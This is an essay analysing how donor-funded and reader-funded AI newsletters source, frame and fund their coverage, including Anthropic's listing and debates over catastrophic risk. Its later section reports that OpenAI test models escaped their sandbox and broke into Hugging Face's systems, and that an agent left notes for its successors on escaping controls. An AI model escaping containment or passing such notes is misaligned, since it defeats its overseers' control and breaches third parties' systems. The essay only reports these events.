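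Ball described his hiring in *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution. A week or two after the 2024 election, he published a post on what he thought the new government should do about AI. It did reasonably well, and some acquaintances joining the administration contacted him. Through them and others he knew, he began talking to Michael Kratsios, the future head of the office, who asked whether he would like to come into government.

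Ball's contacts could explain much of this even without the newsletter. The Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball*, a critical profile by a watchdog group, points out that Kratsios used to sit on the board of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where Ball has been a fellow. It lists four other people with ties to the think tank who went to work in the administration. But Ball had spent most of his career managing other people's research and had no formal background in policy writing. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, attributes Ball's rise to his writing on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Most likely, Ball made his reputation through the newsletter, and his contacts then helped him use it to get a job in the administration.

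But the newsletter may not have changed any official's mind. Ball is a conservative who took up AI policy partly out of alarm at what he called "doom narratives" and at proposals for strict regulation. The incoming administration also wanted less regulation. His posts showed the people doing the hiring that he agreed with them and knew the subject. He said he would have published much the same advice if Kamala Harris had won, though with less hope of seeing it adopted. It seems very unlikely that her administration would have given him the same job.

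Ball's case doesn't count in favour of subscriptions, because Hyperdimensional is free and paying for it is optional. Mercatus Center's *Dean W. Ball* records that he was a research fellow there, at a university think tank that, like most, relies on donors. A salary from elsewhere let him publish all his writing for free, much as Coefficient Giving's money does for Transformer. Mercatus's donors have quite different concerns from the AI safety community's, but free articles spread just as well with their support.

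Once he was in government, Ball had very little time to read. He told Labenz that he had 30 to 40 unread messages at any moment. In another podcast interview, on *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), he said he sometimes had 20 minutes or an hour to think through a complicated question. In both interviews he advised people to work out their policy ideas before taking office, because they wouldn't get the chance afterwards.

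If other officials work like this, the good or harm a publication does comes mostly from what people read before they have any power. A graduate student who reads Asterisk in 2024 might half-remember one of its arguments while drafting a regulation in 2029. Donors can wait five years for a result like that. A reader-funded newsletter can reach the same student, but it needs enough other paying readers to keep going in the meantime.

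Personal contact continued to shape Ball's work after he was hired. In *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview with Statecraft, a newsletter about how government works, he said he had sought advice from the newsletter's host and from people who had worked in his office under earlier presidents. A former guest of the newsletter told him to visit the agencies in person, which he found enormously useful. That advice came in a private conversation, so a citation search would not find it.

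Ball also told Statecraft that his office had only 25 or 30 staff and no formal power, but had influence because it drafted the Action Plan. Agencies sent in comments, some of them contradictory, and the person writing the document decided which to accept. One reader in that position may matter more than thousands of others, and a newsletter could gain or lose that reader without any visible change in its readership figures.

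We know about Ball because he succeeded. Plenty of other people must have written thoughtful weekly newsletters for 3,000 subscribers without hearing from the White House, and we can't tell from his case how many. Avoq's *LinkedIn emerges as the only shared platform* (2025) describes Washington insiders' trust as shifting from institutions to individuals, which may favour writers like him. The shift would help well-known writers under either funding model and make things harder for a publication such as Transformer, where several reporters write under a title that is still fairly new.

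Ball left the White House in August 2025, believing he could do more for the Action Plan from outside. In June 2026, Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he would lead a new team on the company's policy and internal governance. A month later, in Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026), a senior official and a key adviser to the administration attacked his views on regulation. Both critics might have been included in a count of readers in government.

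## Where their information comes from

An official who relies on a newsletter also relies on its writer's sources. In the specialist AI press, a source could be a leaker, a tax filing, the head of a chip company or another newsroom.

Original reporting means finding out something nobody has published, by talking to people or reading records. Publications can also commission experts to write essays about their own fields. A digest summarises what other people have published, and commentary and interviews depend on one writer's judgement and contacts. Many publications mix these. Transformer, for example, breaks stories, runs opinion pieces by outsiders and summarises the week's news.

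| Way of working | Examples | Main cost | Who tends to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reporting | Transformer, Platformer | Reporters' time, including time spent on stories that come to nothing | Donors for work in public records; readers for scoops about famous companies |
| Essays by experts | Asterisk, AI Frontiers | Editors' time and contributors' fees | Donors |
| Digests | AI Safety Newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase | Reading time | Donors or readers |
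| Commentary and interviews | Stratechery, Interconnects | Years of building up knowledge and contacts | Readers, or the writer's other employer |

The last column describes tendencies, and there are exceptions such as Platformer, which pays for reporting with subscriptions. But some reporting is very hard to fund that way. If a reporter costs $150,000 a year, two weeks on one investigation cost about $5,800. To recover that, a newsletter would need about 45 new subscribers at Interconnects' price, or 85 at Understanding AI's. An article about the tax filings of a small political nonprofit probably wouldn't bring in that many.

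### What Transformer promises its sources

Transformer treats every conversation as on the record unless the source and the reporter agree otherwise beforehand. On the record, the reporter can quote the source by name. On background, the reporter can quote the source but must identify them by an agreed description, such as "a former OpenAI employee". Off the record, the reporter can't use the information unless they get it from somewhere else.

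Reporters may never attribute a press officer's words to "a source familiar". The rule is useful because the phrase makes a company's official line sound like inside knowledge.

Transformer doesn't let sources approve their quotes after an on-the-record interview or see drafts. A reporter may check a technical detail with them but will consider only factual changes. However, Transformer will talk to people off the record and then discuss which parts they would like to put on the record. An executive who asked for this would get something close to quote approval, because he could decide after the interview which sentences to release.

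Transformer gives anyone it criticises a chance to respond before publication. Its reporters use AI tools for research, drafting and editing, and the results go through the same fact-checking as everything else.

Anonymous sources have supplied some of Transformer's best stories. Three of the 12 articles listed on its policy page from late October 2025 to late January 2026 were exclusives. One revealed a draft of President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. Another, which relied on unnamed sources, said that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, wanted to replace the whole text of the RAISE Act, her state's AI safety bill, with that of California's SB 53. Readers had to take the second story on trust when it appeared. By 12 December, Transformer had reported that Trump had signed an order and that Hochul had gutted the bill, so both exclusives proved largely accurate.

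Transformer's decision not to disclose friendships matters most for stories like the one about Hochul. Suppose a reporter hears about a draft bill from an old housemate who now works at an AI safety nonprofit. She might describe him only as someone who had seen the draft, and readers wouldn't learn who employed him or that he was her friend. Even if the tip were accurate, she might not think to ask why he wanted it published that week, or to call someone who would explain the bill differently.

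A good argument for the rule is that disclosing a friendship could help an employer work out who had talked. A reporter could avoid that by telling only her editor. Transformer already requires freelancers to tell their editor about potential conflicts, though it doesn't say whether friendships count.

### The American Resolve investigation

On 29 January 2026, Transformer published *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, Shakeel Hashim's investigation of the nonprofit American Resolve. Most of his evidence was public. The article began with Nathan Leamer, who ran the Digital First Project, a technology policy group. Congressional committees and the White House had quoted him. He had also become head of Build American AI, the advocacy arm of a political spending network that the AI industry funds to oppose state regulation.

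Hashim found that the Digital First Project was not a separate legal entity. Leamer told him it was a project within American Resolve, which a vice president of the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory had set up in 2022. Leamer was also a vice president at the firm at the time. Hashim then read American Resolve's tax filings in ProPublica's free database and found that it had paid Targeted Victory $200,405 in 2022 and $344,038 in 2023.

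Those payments made up 82% of what American Resolve spent in the two years, which supports the headline. But they were only 52% of the donations it received, because it didn't spend everything it raised. The 2024 filing lists total spending of $157,500 but not where it went, so the present tense in "sending most of its money" goes slightly beyond the evidence. The filings also don't show how much Targeted Victory kept. They list the payments as media placement and field services, and a firm that places advertisements usually passes much of the money on to whoever runs them.

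Hashim also pointed out that, according to a 2022 Washington Post report, Meta had hired Targeted Victory to turn the public against TikTok, and that the Digital First Project ran advertisements against TikTok in early 2023. He did not show that Meta had paid for those advertisements, but he wrote that the relationship "raises questions" about the group's independence, which seems about right.

Leamer was the only person named in the article who answered Hashim's questions about American Resolve. Its founder, its current head and Targeted Victory did not respond. Leamer disputed none of the figures but said Transformer's funders were on "an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI". Hashim honored the right of reply by printing this attack on Transformer, and he linked to a list of the funders. Readers could also check the payments without trusting Hashim or his donors.

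Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, published the month before, had relied more on what people said. It used company filings to trace former Targeted Victory staff through the industry's campaign groups, but it also quoted two critics, Brendan Fischer of the Campaign Legal Center and Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project. For the industry's side, it used a quotation that industry leaders had given the Wall Street Journal. Its mix of voices was less balanced, although readers could tell who was speaking.

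Transformer has also investigated its own side. *The Influence Machine*, an article in another Substack newsletter, mentions a Transformer investigation of Public First Action, the main political group campaigning for AI safety. Transformer reported that the group named transparency among its top issues while keeping some of its donors secret. A publication that existed only to help the AI safety community would probably not have run that story.

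Transformer has kept up this kind of work. For *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*, its reporters searched election records for spending by Innovation Council Action, a pro-Trump group, and found none at the federal level. Its *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists individual payments with links to the official filings. The tracker labels groups from the industry's network "Pro-innovation", a term those groups would probably choose for themselves.

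### Experts who write about their own field

Asterisk gets its information mainly from its contributors. Writers pitch articles in a short summary, and the editors commission pieces to fit each issue's theme. In October 2026, Asterisk was still taking pitches for a winter issue on secrets. Because the editors choose themes well ahead, the print magazine can't follow the week's news, but its writers have time to investigate one question properly. Articles on its blog are usually shorter.

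The magazine calls its team pedantic and says it is for people who have "chased every claim back to its source". Pedantic editing is useful when a contributor knows far more about the subject than most readers. A specialist can easily leave unstated an assumption that everyone in the field shares, and a stubborn editor may be the only person who asks about it before publication.

However, editing can't remove a contributor's interests. The people who know most about testing AI models for dangerous abilities tend to work at AI companies or at nonprofits that test models. If one of them writes an essay arguing that governments should require more testing, it may be excellent, but the author's employer would benefit from the policy.

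Asterisk's description of itself gives no breakdown of its contributors by employer, and nobody else seems to have published one. Anyone could make a rough count for an AI issue by looking up its authors. Suppose four of 12 worked at AI safety organisations, two at AI companies, three at universities and three elsewhere. Half would then have an employer with a direct stake in the debate. The share of authors with a stake could be higher, since a professor may have a grant from the magazine's donor, or lower, since someone at a safety nonprofit may write about something unrelated to its work.

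A count would also not measure disagreement between authors. Asterisk says it ran a long debate on whether AI will cause economic growth, and it claims to be the only magazine to have published both Aella, who writes about sex, and Lyman Stone, a demographer. It says all views are the contributors' own, "especially where they contradict each other". Two economists at the same university could easily give readers a wider range of opinion on growth than two authors from different kinds of organisation who agree.

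Transformer's opinion section raises a simpler version of the same problem. In November 2025, for example, Jess Whittlestone argued there that people can keep AI safety policy alive even when governments aren't interested. Transformer says it will always disclose the affiliation of an author who represents a company. If Alex Bores, the New York politician who sponsored the RAISE Act, writes in favour of the act, readers need only know that he sponsored it. They would learn less from the job title of someone at a little-known think tank, because few would know what the think tank wanted or who funded it.

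### Executives and engineers

Ben Thompson can get hour-long interviews with people who rarely talk to small publications. For Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), he interviewed Huang in person just after Huang left the stage at Nvidia's annual conference. It was their fifth interview since March 2022. Stratechery published a lightly edited transcript, so readers could see the questions as well as the answers.

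Thompson's knowledge of the subject improved the interview, because he noticed a contradiction that a reporter who didn't follow chips closely would probably have missed. A year earlier, Huang had argued that Nvidia's chips could handle every trade-off between serving many users at once and answering each one quickly. Now Nvidia was adding technology from another chip designer, Groq, for the fastest answers. Thompson remembered Huang's earlier slide and asked about the change. Huang replied that Nvidia still covered the whole range better than anyone else, but that Groq's technology extended it at the fast end.

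Still, an interview mainly gives readers what the executive chooses to tell them. Huang said a large AI data centre using a gigawatt of power costs perhaps $50 billion to $60 billion, and that most of this goes on computing and networking equipment, which his company sells. He also complained about the influence in Washington of "doomers", a dismissive word for people who fear catastrophe from AI, and they cannot reply in an interview with him.

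Access also gives a writer a reason to be polite. An executive who dislikes Thompson's questions can turn down a sixth interview, and his subscribers would lose something they enjoy. There is no sign that he has softened a question for this reason, but softening would be hard to spot. Transformer's reporters face a similar temptation with the researchers and officials who leak to them.

Technical writers need less access. Sebastian Raschka explains how language models work, and Nathan Lambert trains them, so they can judge a new paper or model for themselves. Their newsletters cost little to produce because they gained most of their expertise through earlier study and other jobs. However, Lambert's other work creates conflicts of interest, including those from advisory roles he discloses.

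In his free newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark summarises new research papers, explains why he thinks each one matters, and often finishes with a short piece of science fiction. Clark, a former Bloomberg reporter, started the newsletter in 2016. He was later policy director at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic. The newsletter doesn't need subscriptions or grants because he earns his living at an AI company.

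Clark understands what the companies are trying to do better than almost any outside journalist. Readers can check his summaries against the papers, but it is harder for them to notice papers he leaves out. He must also know a good deal about Anthropic's unreleased work that he can't print.

His conflict of interest is also unusually large. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for Tech Policy Press, reports that the company's founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. When Clark writes that a rival's model is disappointing or that a new law makes sense, he is commenting on the prospects of a company he helps to control. Most readers of Import AI will know where he works, which is better disclosure than many newsletters provide, but they can't tell from that which of his opinions his job has affected.

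### How they covered Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Writers covering the event had much the same facts available but chose different ones to use. One event isn't enough to establish how donor-funded and reader-funded publications generally behave.

Newcomer, which sells subscriptions, published early coverage of Anthropic's IPO plans in *Anthropic's IPO Can't Wait Forever* (Dotan, Hillier and Renbarger, 2026). In late October, Anthropic published its prospectus, which tells investors about its finances and risks. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, summarised the prospectus in *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks*, and Transformer covered it in *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, came out after trading began and reported the accusations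 against Anthropic.

| Coverage | Date | Figures near the top | Where the figures came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dotan and colleagues | 2 October | 2025 operating loss of about $8 billion; $518 billion in spending commitments | Reuters, which had obtained what appeared to be a draft prospectus |
| Latent Space | Late October | Operating profit of $1 billion in the second quarter; $134 billion in cash | The prospectus |
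| Hashim and colleagues | 30 October | Net loss of $80.7 billion and revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 | The prospectus |
| Hiscott and Hendrycks | 24 November | More than $81 billion raised, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion | Associated Press |

Latent Space and Transformer used the same prospectus, but Latent Space's headline suggested that Anthropic had started to make money, while Transformer's opening summary suggested that it was losing money very quickly. Latent Space also reported that the company had used up only $10 billion since it was founded, so most of the $80.7 billion can't have been cash. It was probably an accounting charge of some kind, but Transformer's summary didn't explain that.

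Donor funding doesn't necessarily explain the choice of an alarming number, since Newcomer, which is funded by subscriptions, also chose a loss and a huge spending commitment. Newcomer added that those figures predated Opus 4.6, the model that had since sharply increased Anthropic's revenue. The difference between Latent Space and Transformer may have more to do with their readers than with their funding, since engineers and policy staff want to know different things about a company.

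The writers also took many of their facts from general and business newsrooms. Reuters, not Newcomer, obtained the draft. The figures in Parekh (2026), published in an analyst's weekly digest called *AI*, came from CNBC and The Information. Digests, whether supported by donors or readers, are cheap to produce partly because other newsrooms have already paid for the reporting.

Figures in a newsletter can differ slightly from those in the original source. The $81 billion in the AI Safety Newsletter is the size of Anthropic's whole share offering. Anthropic (2026) announced that existing shareholders were selling about 24 million of the 980 million shares on offer, and that it would not receive that money. At $83 a share, the company itself therefore raised about $79.4 billion before costs.

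Estimates of Anthropic's value varied much more. Transformer put it at $1.3 trillion, the AI Safety Newsletter at $1.5 trillion and Parekh at $1.76 trillion. Parekh used the first day's closing price and counted shares that people had a right to but didn't yet own. At the offer price, his figure would be $1.5 trillion. Transformer probably left out the shares that people didn't yet own. All three could be right, but a reader who saw only one wouldn't know that the choice of method could change the estimate by more than $400 billion.

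The publications also differed in whose opinions they reported. Transformer's October briefing opened its selection of reactions with Sigal Samuel of Vox, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* and Senator Elizabeth Warren. Samuel and Irving wanted Anthropic to stop, Kokotajlo wanted it to slow down first, and Warren worried about the public's savings as well as catastrophe. All their remarks came from social media or other people's articles, so this part of Transformer was also a digest.

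Other writers worked mainly from the prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, said it showed how Anthropic's message to investors differed from what the company said elsewhere, and he called Anthropic "a frustrating company". Stokel-Walker examined who could overrule Anthropic's management and found that an independent trust would appoint most of the directors. Kevin Frazier had covered the same arrangement for Transformer in October. Mowshowitz's reader-funded publication and the donor-funded Transformer both looked closely at who controls the company.

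Freelancers also carry ideas and contacts from one publication to another. Stokel-Walker had written for Transformer about child safety a year earlier, so his article and Frazier's don't come from two entirely separate groups of journalists.

The AI Safety Newsletter was open about its publisher's part in the MisAnthropic Statement, but Transformer gave less detail. Transformer's 20 November briefing, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), quoted the statement and then a post by Dan Hendrycks, whom it described as "one of its signatories". He also directed the organisation behind the statement. In the post, Hendrycks said that many safety groups agreed with the statement in private but were afraid of losing money or relationships if they signed. Readers could not check this claim, so it would have helped them to know how much he had at stake in the campaign.

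The same briefing quoted Jasmine Sun's New York Times article on disagreements among Anthropic's employees. Hashim and colleagues did not mention beside the quotation that Sun had received a stipend from Tarbell, Transformer's publisher. Transformer's rules didn't require them to, because Sun neither funds Transformer nor works for a funder. A growing number of other journalists who cover AI have also received money from Tarbell.

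## How they write about catastrophic risk

If donors' fears about AI influence what these publications print, the effect should be easiest to find in articles about catastrophic risk. Critics usually ask whether the coverage is alarmist, which can refer to how often a publication mentions catastrophe, how likely it says catastrophe is, how emotional its language is, or what laws it supports.

A newsletter can be extreme in one of these ways and mild in another. Ed Zitron, a scathing critic of AI companies, sells a newsletter for $70 a year. In *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands* (2026), he advertised a coming issue called "The Hater's Guide to AI Debt", about how enthusiasm for OpenAI and Anthropic had endangered debt markets and perhaps his readers' pensions. His language is fierce, but a debt crisis is much less severe than mass death or human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter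 would seem less alarmist than Zitron's from its language alone, because it explains events in short, plain paragraphs with hardly an angry word, but some of those paragraphs are about AI that could escape human control.

### What the editors say they believe

Transformer's standards document states the publication's beliefs before discussing its funding. The publication believes there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to building AI that would radically reshape it, and some chance that such AI would endanger society as a whole. It doesn't claim to know how likely either is, or when to expect it.

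This commits Transformer to very little, since someone who put the chance at 2% and someone who put it at 60% could both agree. *AISN #78*, an August 2026 issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported that the nonprofit SecureBio had used similar words, calling the risk that an Anthropic model would help someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon "very low but not negligible".

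The premise probably affects what Transformer covers more than it affects how likely the publication says disaster is. An editor who looks at AI "through that lens", in the document's words, will send a reporter to find out why a model escaped from a test before sending one to try out new office software.

When Shakeel Hashim launched Transformer, he called it "unashamedly opinionated", like his former employer, the Economist. In its standards document, Transformer encourages staff to share their own views, promises a wide range of perspectives, and says that the only correct response to the current state of AI is deep uncertainty.

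Asterisk doesn't seem to have an official position on AI. The closest thing to one is a disclosure in *More Was Possible*, a book review from September 2025, in which Collier, the magazine's editor, wrote that she seriously worries about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Her opinion isn't the magazine's policy, but she does commission its articles. Readers were also more likely to see the disclosure in a review than on an editorial standards page, which few people open.

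The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named their newsletter AI as Normal Technology after their thesis that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. It was previously called AI Snake Oil and dealt mainly with the present and near future. They are as open about their premise as Transformer is about its own.

### Donor-funded articles that criticise the worriers

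In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 20,000-word essay on the disasters that advanced AI might bring, including bioterrorism and systems that nobody could control. Hashim's response in Transformer, *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, was largely about timing. Amodei expected powerful AI within a year or two, but he wanted governments to start with transparency laws and add stricter rules later if the evidence called for them. Hashim pointed out that California took nearly three years after ChatGPT's release to pass SB 53, a fairly mild transparency law. If Amodei's timeline was right, the stricter rules would probably come too late.

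Hashim also criticised Anthropic for watering down bills and for taking investment from the sort of undemocratic countries Amodei had warned about. This is good evidence against the common suspicion that a publication close to the AI safety community would go easy on the company that talks most about safety. But Hashim wanted stronger laws, sooner, and wrote that Amodei's caution could be literally fatal. He gave no probability of his own and reasoned throughout from Amodei's forecast.

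A better test is Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, it will kill everyone. Few people make a more alarming case, and Collier's review was very negative.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity will get only one chance to make a superintelligence safe, so engineers can't learn from their mistakes as they usually do. Collier's main objection was that this follows only if the dangerous AI will be so different from earlier systems that studying those systems is useless. If AI improves more or less continuously, she argued, researchers will have many chances to find out what goes wrong. She found that the book spent two sentences of its introduction on the idea of a sudden leap and never defended it.

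Collier also thought the authors used evidence selectively. Yudkowsky had reached his main conclusions by 2008, when he expected programmers to write an AI's code by hand. Companies instead train their models on enormous amounts of human writing, which might make the models less alien, yet his conclusions hadn't changed. The book answers five objections to its claim that AI would want to kill us, and Collier said people had already raised all five in 2008.

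Yudkowsky told Collier that his argument didn't depend on a sudden leap. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, challenged her on the same point, and she conceded in a reply that she had stated it too strongly. She still held that the book's story depended on a radical break between the first human-level AI and everything before it.

Transformer's *Book Review* was more favorable about the argument but harsher about the prose, which the reviewer found "unbearably smug". The reviewer still saw gaps in the argument, saying the authors hadn't explained why an AI with strange goals would necessarily exterminate people, given that people could wipe out monkeys and haven't. But the reviewer agreed that companies must stop building more powerful AI at some point unless somebody works out how to make it safe. One reader commented that personal taste was hard to argue with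 and asked whether the reviewer disagreed with any of the arguments.

Collier mentioned that the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, who both have paying subscribers, had recommended the book to general readers despite some doubts. If donor money made writers more alarmed and subscriptions made them more sceptical, we would expect the opposite. Four opinions of one book can't refute that theory, but they are evidence against a simple version of it.

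Asterisk has also published writers who think the whole subject is overblown. In November 2025 it published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan, Kapoor, three people who co-wrote the superintelligence scenario *AI 2027*, and Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who wrote the article's first draft. The article began at a workshop where Carlini, Kapoor and one of the *AI 2027* authors spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, couldn't find any.

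The six agreed that nobody had worked out how to make AI systems behave as people intend. They wanted independent auditors to test frontier models, and they opposed giving current AI control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also agreed that rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous. They disagreed widely about the longer term. The *AI 2027* team's median dates for AI that could do virtually everything people can do ranged from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

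Some of what they agreed on now looks too cautious. A donor-funded magazine published their forecast that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By August 2026, the Center for AI Safety was reporting ten mathematical results from an OpenAI model, each of which solved or substantially advanced a long-standing open problem.

### Arguing about the danger without doubting it

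A critic of donor funding could admire all these articles and still doubt that they show independence from donors. Hashim faulted Amodei for doing too little about the danger, Collier rejected one route to disaster while worrying about others, and Transformer's reviewer wanted a better-written warning. None of the three considered whether the fear itself might be mistaken, the conclusion that would most embarrass their donors.

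Transformer sometimes writes as if its readers shared the AI safety community's problems. *A deal not worth making* discussed whether safety advocates should bargain over a federal law that would override state AI laws, and its headline advised against it. *AI populism's safety problem* discussed why rising public hostility to AI, including a bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt data centres, wasn't working out as traditional safety advocates had hoped. Officials may well want to know about both subjects, but an outsider could feel that the articles were meant for safety advocates planning their strategy.

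Transformer treats sceptics unevenly. In the issue that criticised Amodei, it used the words "Ed Zitron continues to Ed Zitron" to introduce a remark by Zitron about how little AI achieves, then quoted somebody who had "pointed out the obvious" in reply. The next item quoted, without a joke or a rebuttal, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who said that people around him had been predicting since 2017 that human-level AI would arrive within two years.

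Asterisk's joint essay is the best answer to the critic, because Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise and shared fully in the writing. But the essay was meant to find agreement, so it said much less about why they think the worriers are wrong. The fuller argument took place outside the magazine. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response from the *AI 2027* side, lists six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses that it disputes, including that policymakers can treat some risks as "speculative" and give them low priority. If Asterisk ran a long essay in which they defended that thesis, it would be telling readers that its main donor may have spent a lot of money on the wrong problem.

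Publications can reasonably share a premise when the evidence for it is settled, as medical journals do with the germ theory of disease. The evidence about future AI is much less settled, as Transformer acknowledges in its standards document. A publication that recommends deep uncertainty ought to occasionally print a good argument that its central worry is misplaced.

### How far reader-funded writers disagree

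Writers who live on subscriptions disagree about how serious the risk is. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has "severe misalignment problems", meaning that its models pursue aims their makers didn't intend. Ben Thompson is far less worried. Stratechery's *Hugging Face*, a page of one-line summaries of his articles on that company, describes a proposal by Amodei to control the pace of frontier AI as unrealistic and apparently aimed mostly at political control of the technology.

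Narayanan and Kapoor are also sceptics, but they are not typical of this group. Narayanan is a Princeton professor, so he doesn't rely on a newsletter for his living. Zitron does sell subscriptions, but he attacks AI companies for reasons that have little to do with extinction.

On catastrophic risk, Mowshowitz is much closer to Transformer, which donors fund, than to Thompson. So we can infer almost nothing about an author's view of the risk from a newsletter's reliance on subscriptions. We can infer rather more from Coefficient Giving's support, since the publications discussed here that receive it all treat the risk as serious.

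That narrower range may have less to do with grants than with who gives them. Asterisk and Transformer share a major donor, while each subscription writer had to find a separate group of subscribers. Other donors support other opinions, including Dean Ball's when he was at the Mercatus Center. If conservative foundations funded three more AI magazines, donor-funded writing might soon look as varied as reader-funded writing.

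A writer's community seems to predict their level of concern better than their funding does. Collier describes herself as a rationalist, a member of a movement centred on LessWrong that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing about clear thinking and AI. Alexander and Mowshowitz are two of its best-known bloggers. All three take the danger seriously, although donors pay for Collier's magazine and readers pay the other two. Alexander is also connected to the donors, since his ACX Grants programme has given money to Tarbell.

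A wide range of opinion among newsletters doesn't help someone who reads only one. People who paid for a "Hater's Guide" might not want to hear that the AI companies were doing well, and audience capture could make Zitron slower to tell them. A subscriber who wants to hear the other side has to pay for another subscription or read a free publication like Transformer.

### Four newsletters on the Hugging Face break-in

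In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped from their sealed-off environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's live systems, Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Every publication had the same event to explain, which makes differences in tone easier to see.

The comparison below uses one issue from each of the two donor-funded newsletters. Transformer's is *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, its weekly briefing from the week OpenAI admitted responsibility. For the two reader-funded writers, the comparison uses their headlines and their own short summaries of the episode.

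| Newsletter | Headline | Framing | Stated probability of catastrophe | Policy conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety (donors) | "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic" | A warning about models that are hard to contain | None | More escapes may follow unless AI development slows down |
| Transformer (donors) | "DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls" | Top item in the news list; a "watershed moment" in the blurb for a separate article | None | Ideal timing for a bill that would let the government suspend dangerous models |
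| Stratechery (readers) | "OpenAI Hacks Hugging Face, What Happened, Alignment and Paper Clips" | An accident with encouraging lessons | None in the summary | None in the summary |
| Mowshowitz (readers) | "OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation" | Severe misalignment and a total failure of supervision | None in the summary | None in the summary |

None of the writers gives a probability of catastrophe in these texts, so there are no estimates to compare. Even the Center for AI Safety's writers, who said that future models "could take actions that cause catastrophe for humans", didn't say how likely that was, which makes their claim easy to defend and nearly impossible to test.

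The wording of the headlines points readers towards different remedies. In the Center's version, models escape, which raises the question of whether anyone can contain them. Thompson's summary says that OpenAI hacked Hugging Face "accidentally", which suggests that better procedures could help. Mowshowitz blamed both the models and the company that was supposed to supervise them.

The Center's newsletter was less sensational than its headline. It said the damage seemed limited and reported that Anthropic had since found similar escapes by its own models. It argued for slowing down because computer security would take years to become strong enough, while AI was improving much faster. It did not quote anyone who disagreed.

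Transformer argued in its main essay that week for tighter controls on selling chips to China, which suggests that it wanted to do more than frighten people about rogue AI. In the same issue, it quoted nine people on the break-in, three from the AI world and six members of Congress, and none of them thought the fuss was exaggerated. But the people it quoted on Chinese AI models strongly disagreed with one another.

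The issue also said that the timing "couldn't be better" for the Frontier Act, a bill to regulate advanced AI. The phrase makes a serious security failure sound like good luck, though journalists often notice when events help a bill. A reader who opposed the bill might wonder whether Transformer favored it. Transformer's editor, Hashim, argued in *OpenAI’s rogue agents are a wake-up call* that nobody seemed to have a reliable way to restrain extremely powerful AI.

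Other reader-funded writers were at least as alarmed. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* cited a Reuters report that an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, explaining how agents could escape OpenAI's controls. Casey Newton called the revelations about OpenAI's models "the stuff of sci-fi". In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander treated the break-in as something that had obviously been coming. He asked how many similar incidents OpenAI might have kept quiet, and whether the models would have tricked Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way to achieve their goals.

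Lambert (2026), in *Lessons from the hacks*, focused more on institutions. He wrote that companies must keep growing to keep building bigger models, and that neither they nor the government has incentives suited to such fast change. This was in the free opening of an article for paying subscribers, so most people on his mailing list could read his description of the problem but not his full answer.

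It would be hard to guess from these reactions which writers were funded by grants. Transformer used "warning shot", which sounds like a phrase from a safety campaign, in a headline, and the same issue quoted an OpenAI employee using it too. The bigger differences were between Thompson and almost everyone else.

### What a proper count would involve

Researchers usually settle questions about tone with content analysis, in which several people apply the same written rules to a large sample of articles. It is unclear whether anyone has done this for AI newsletters. Even counting how often risk is the lead story is harder than it sounds.

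The Center for AI Safety published 12 issues between mid-June and late November 2026. By a generous count, six of the main headlines are about dangers or safety complaints, including cyberattacks, escaped models and the accusations against Anthropic. The other six are about politics, diplomacy, regulation or new models. It would also be reasonable to leave out most of the cyberattacks, because an attack on a water company isn't a threat to humanity, and this stricter count might be only three.

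Emotional language is similarly hard to measure. In October 2026, Transformer and the AI Safety Newsletter ran headlines within days of each other using words based on "apocalypse". *The cyberpocalypse is here — sort of* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) qualifies its claim in the last two words. The newsletter put "Hackpocalypse" in quotation marks, in a headline about security problems increasing fears of one. A program that counted frightening words would score both headlines as alarming and miss the hedges.

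What counts as a drastic policy also changes over time. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) described a Senate bill that would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. They added that this would in effect make the Trump administration's existing practice official. Coders who had marked support for licensing as extreme a few years earlier would have to decide whether it still was.

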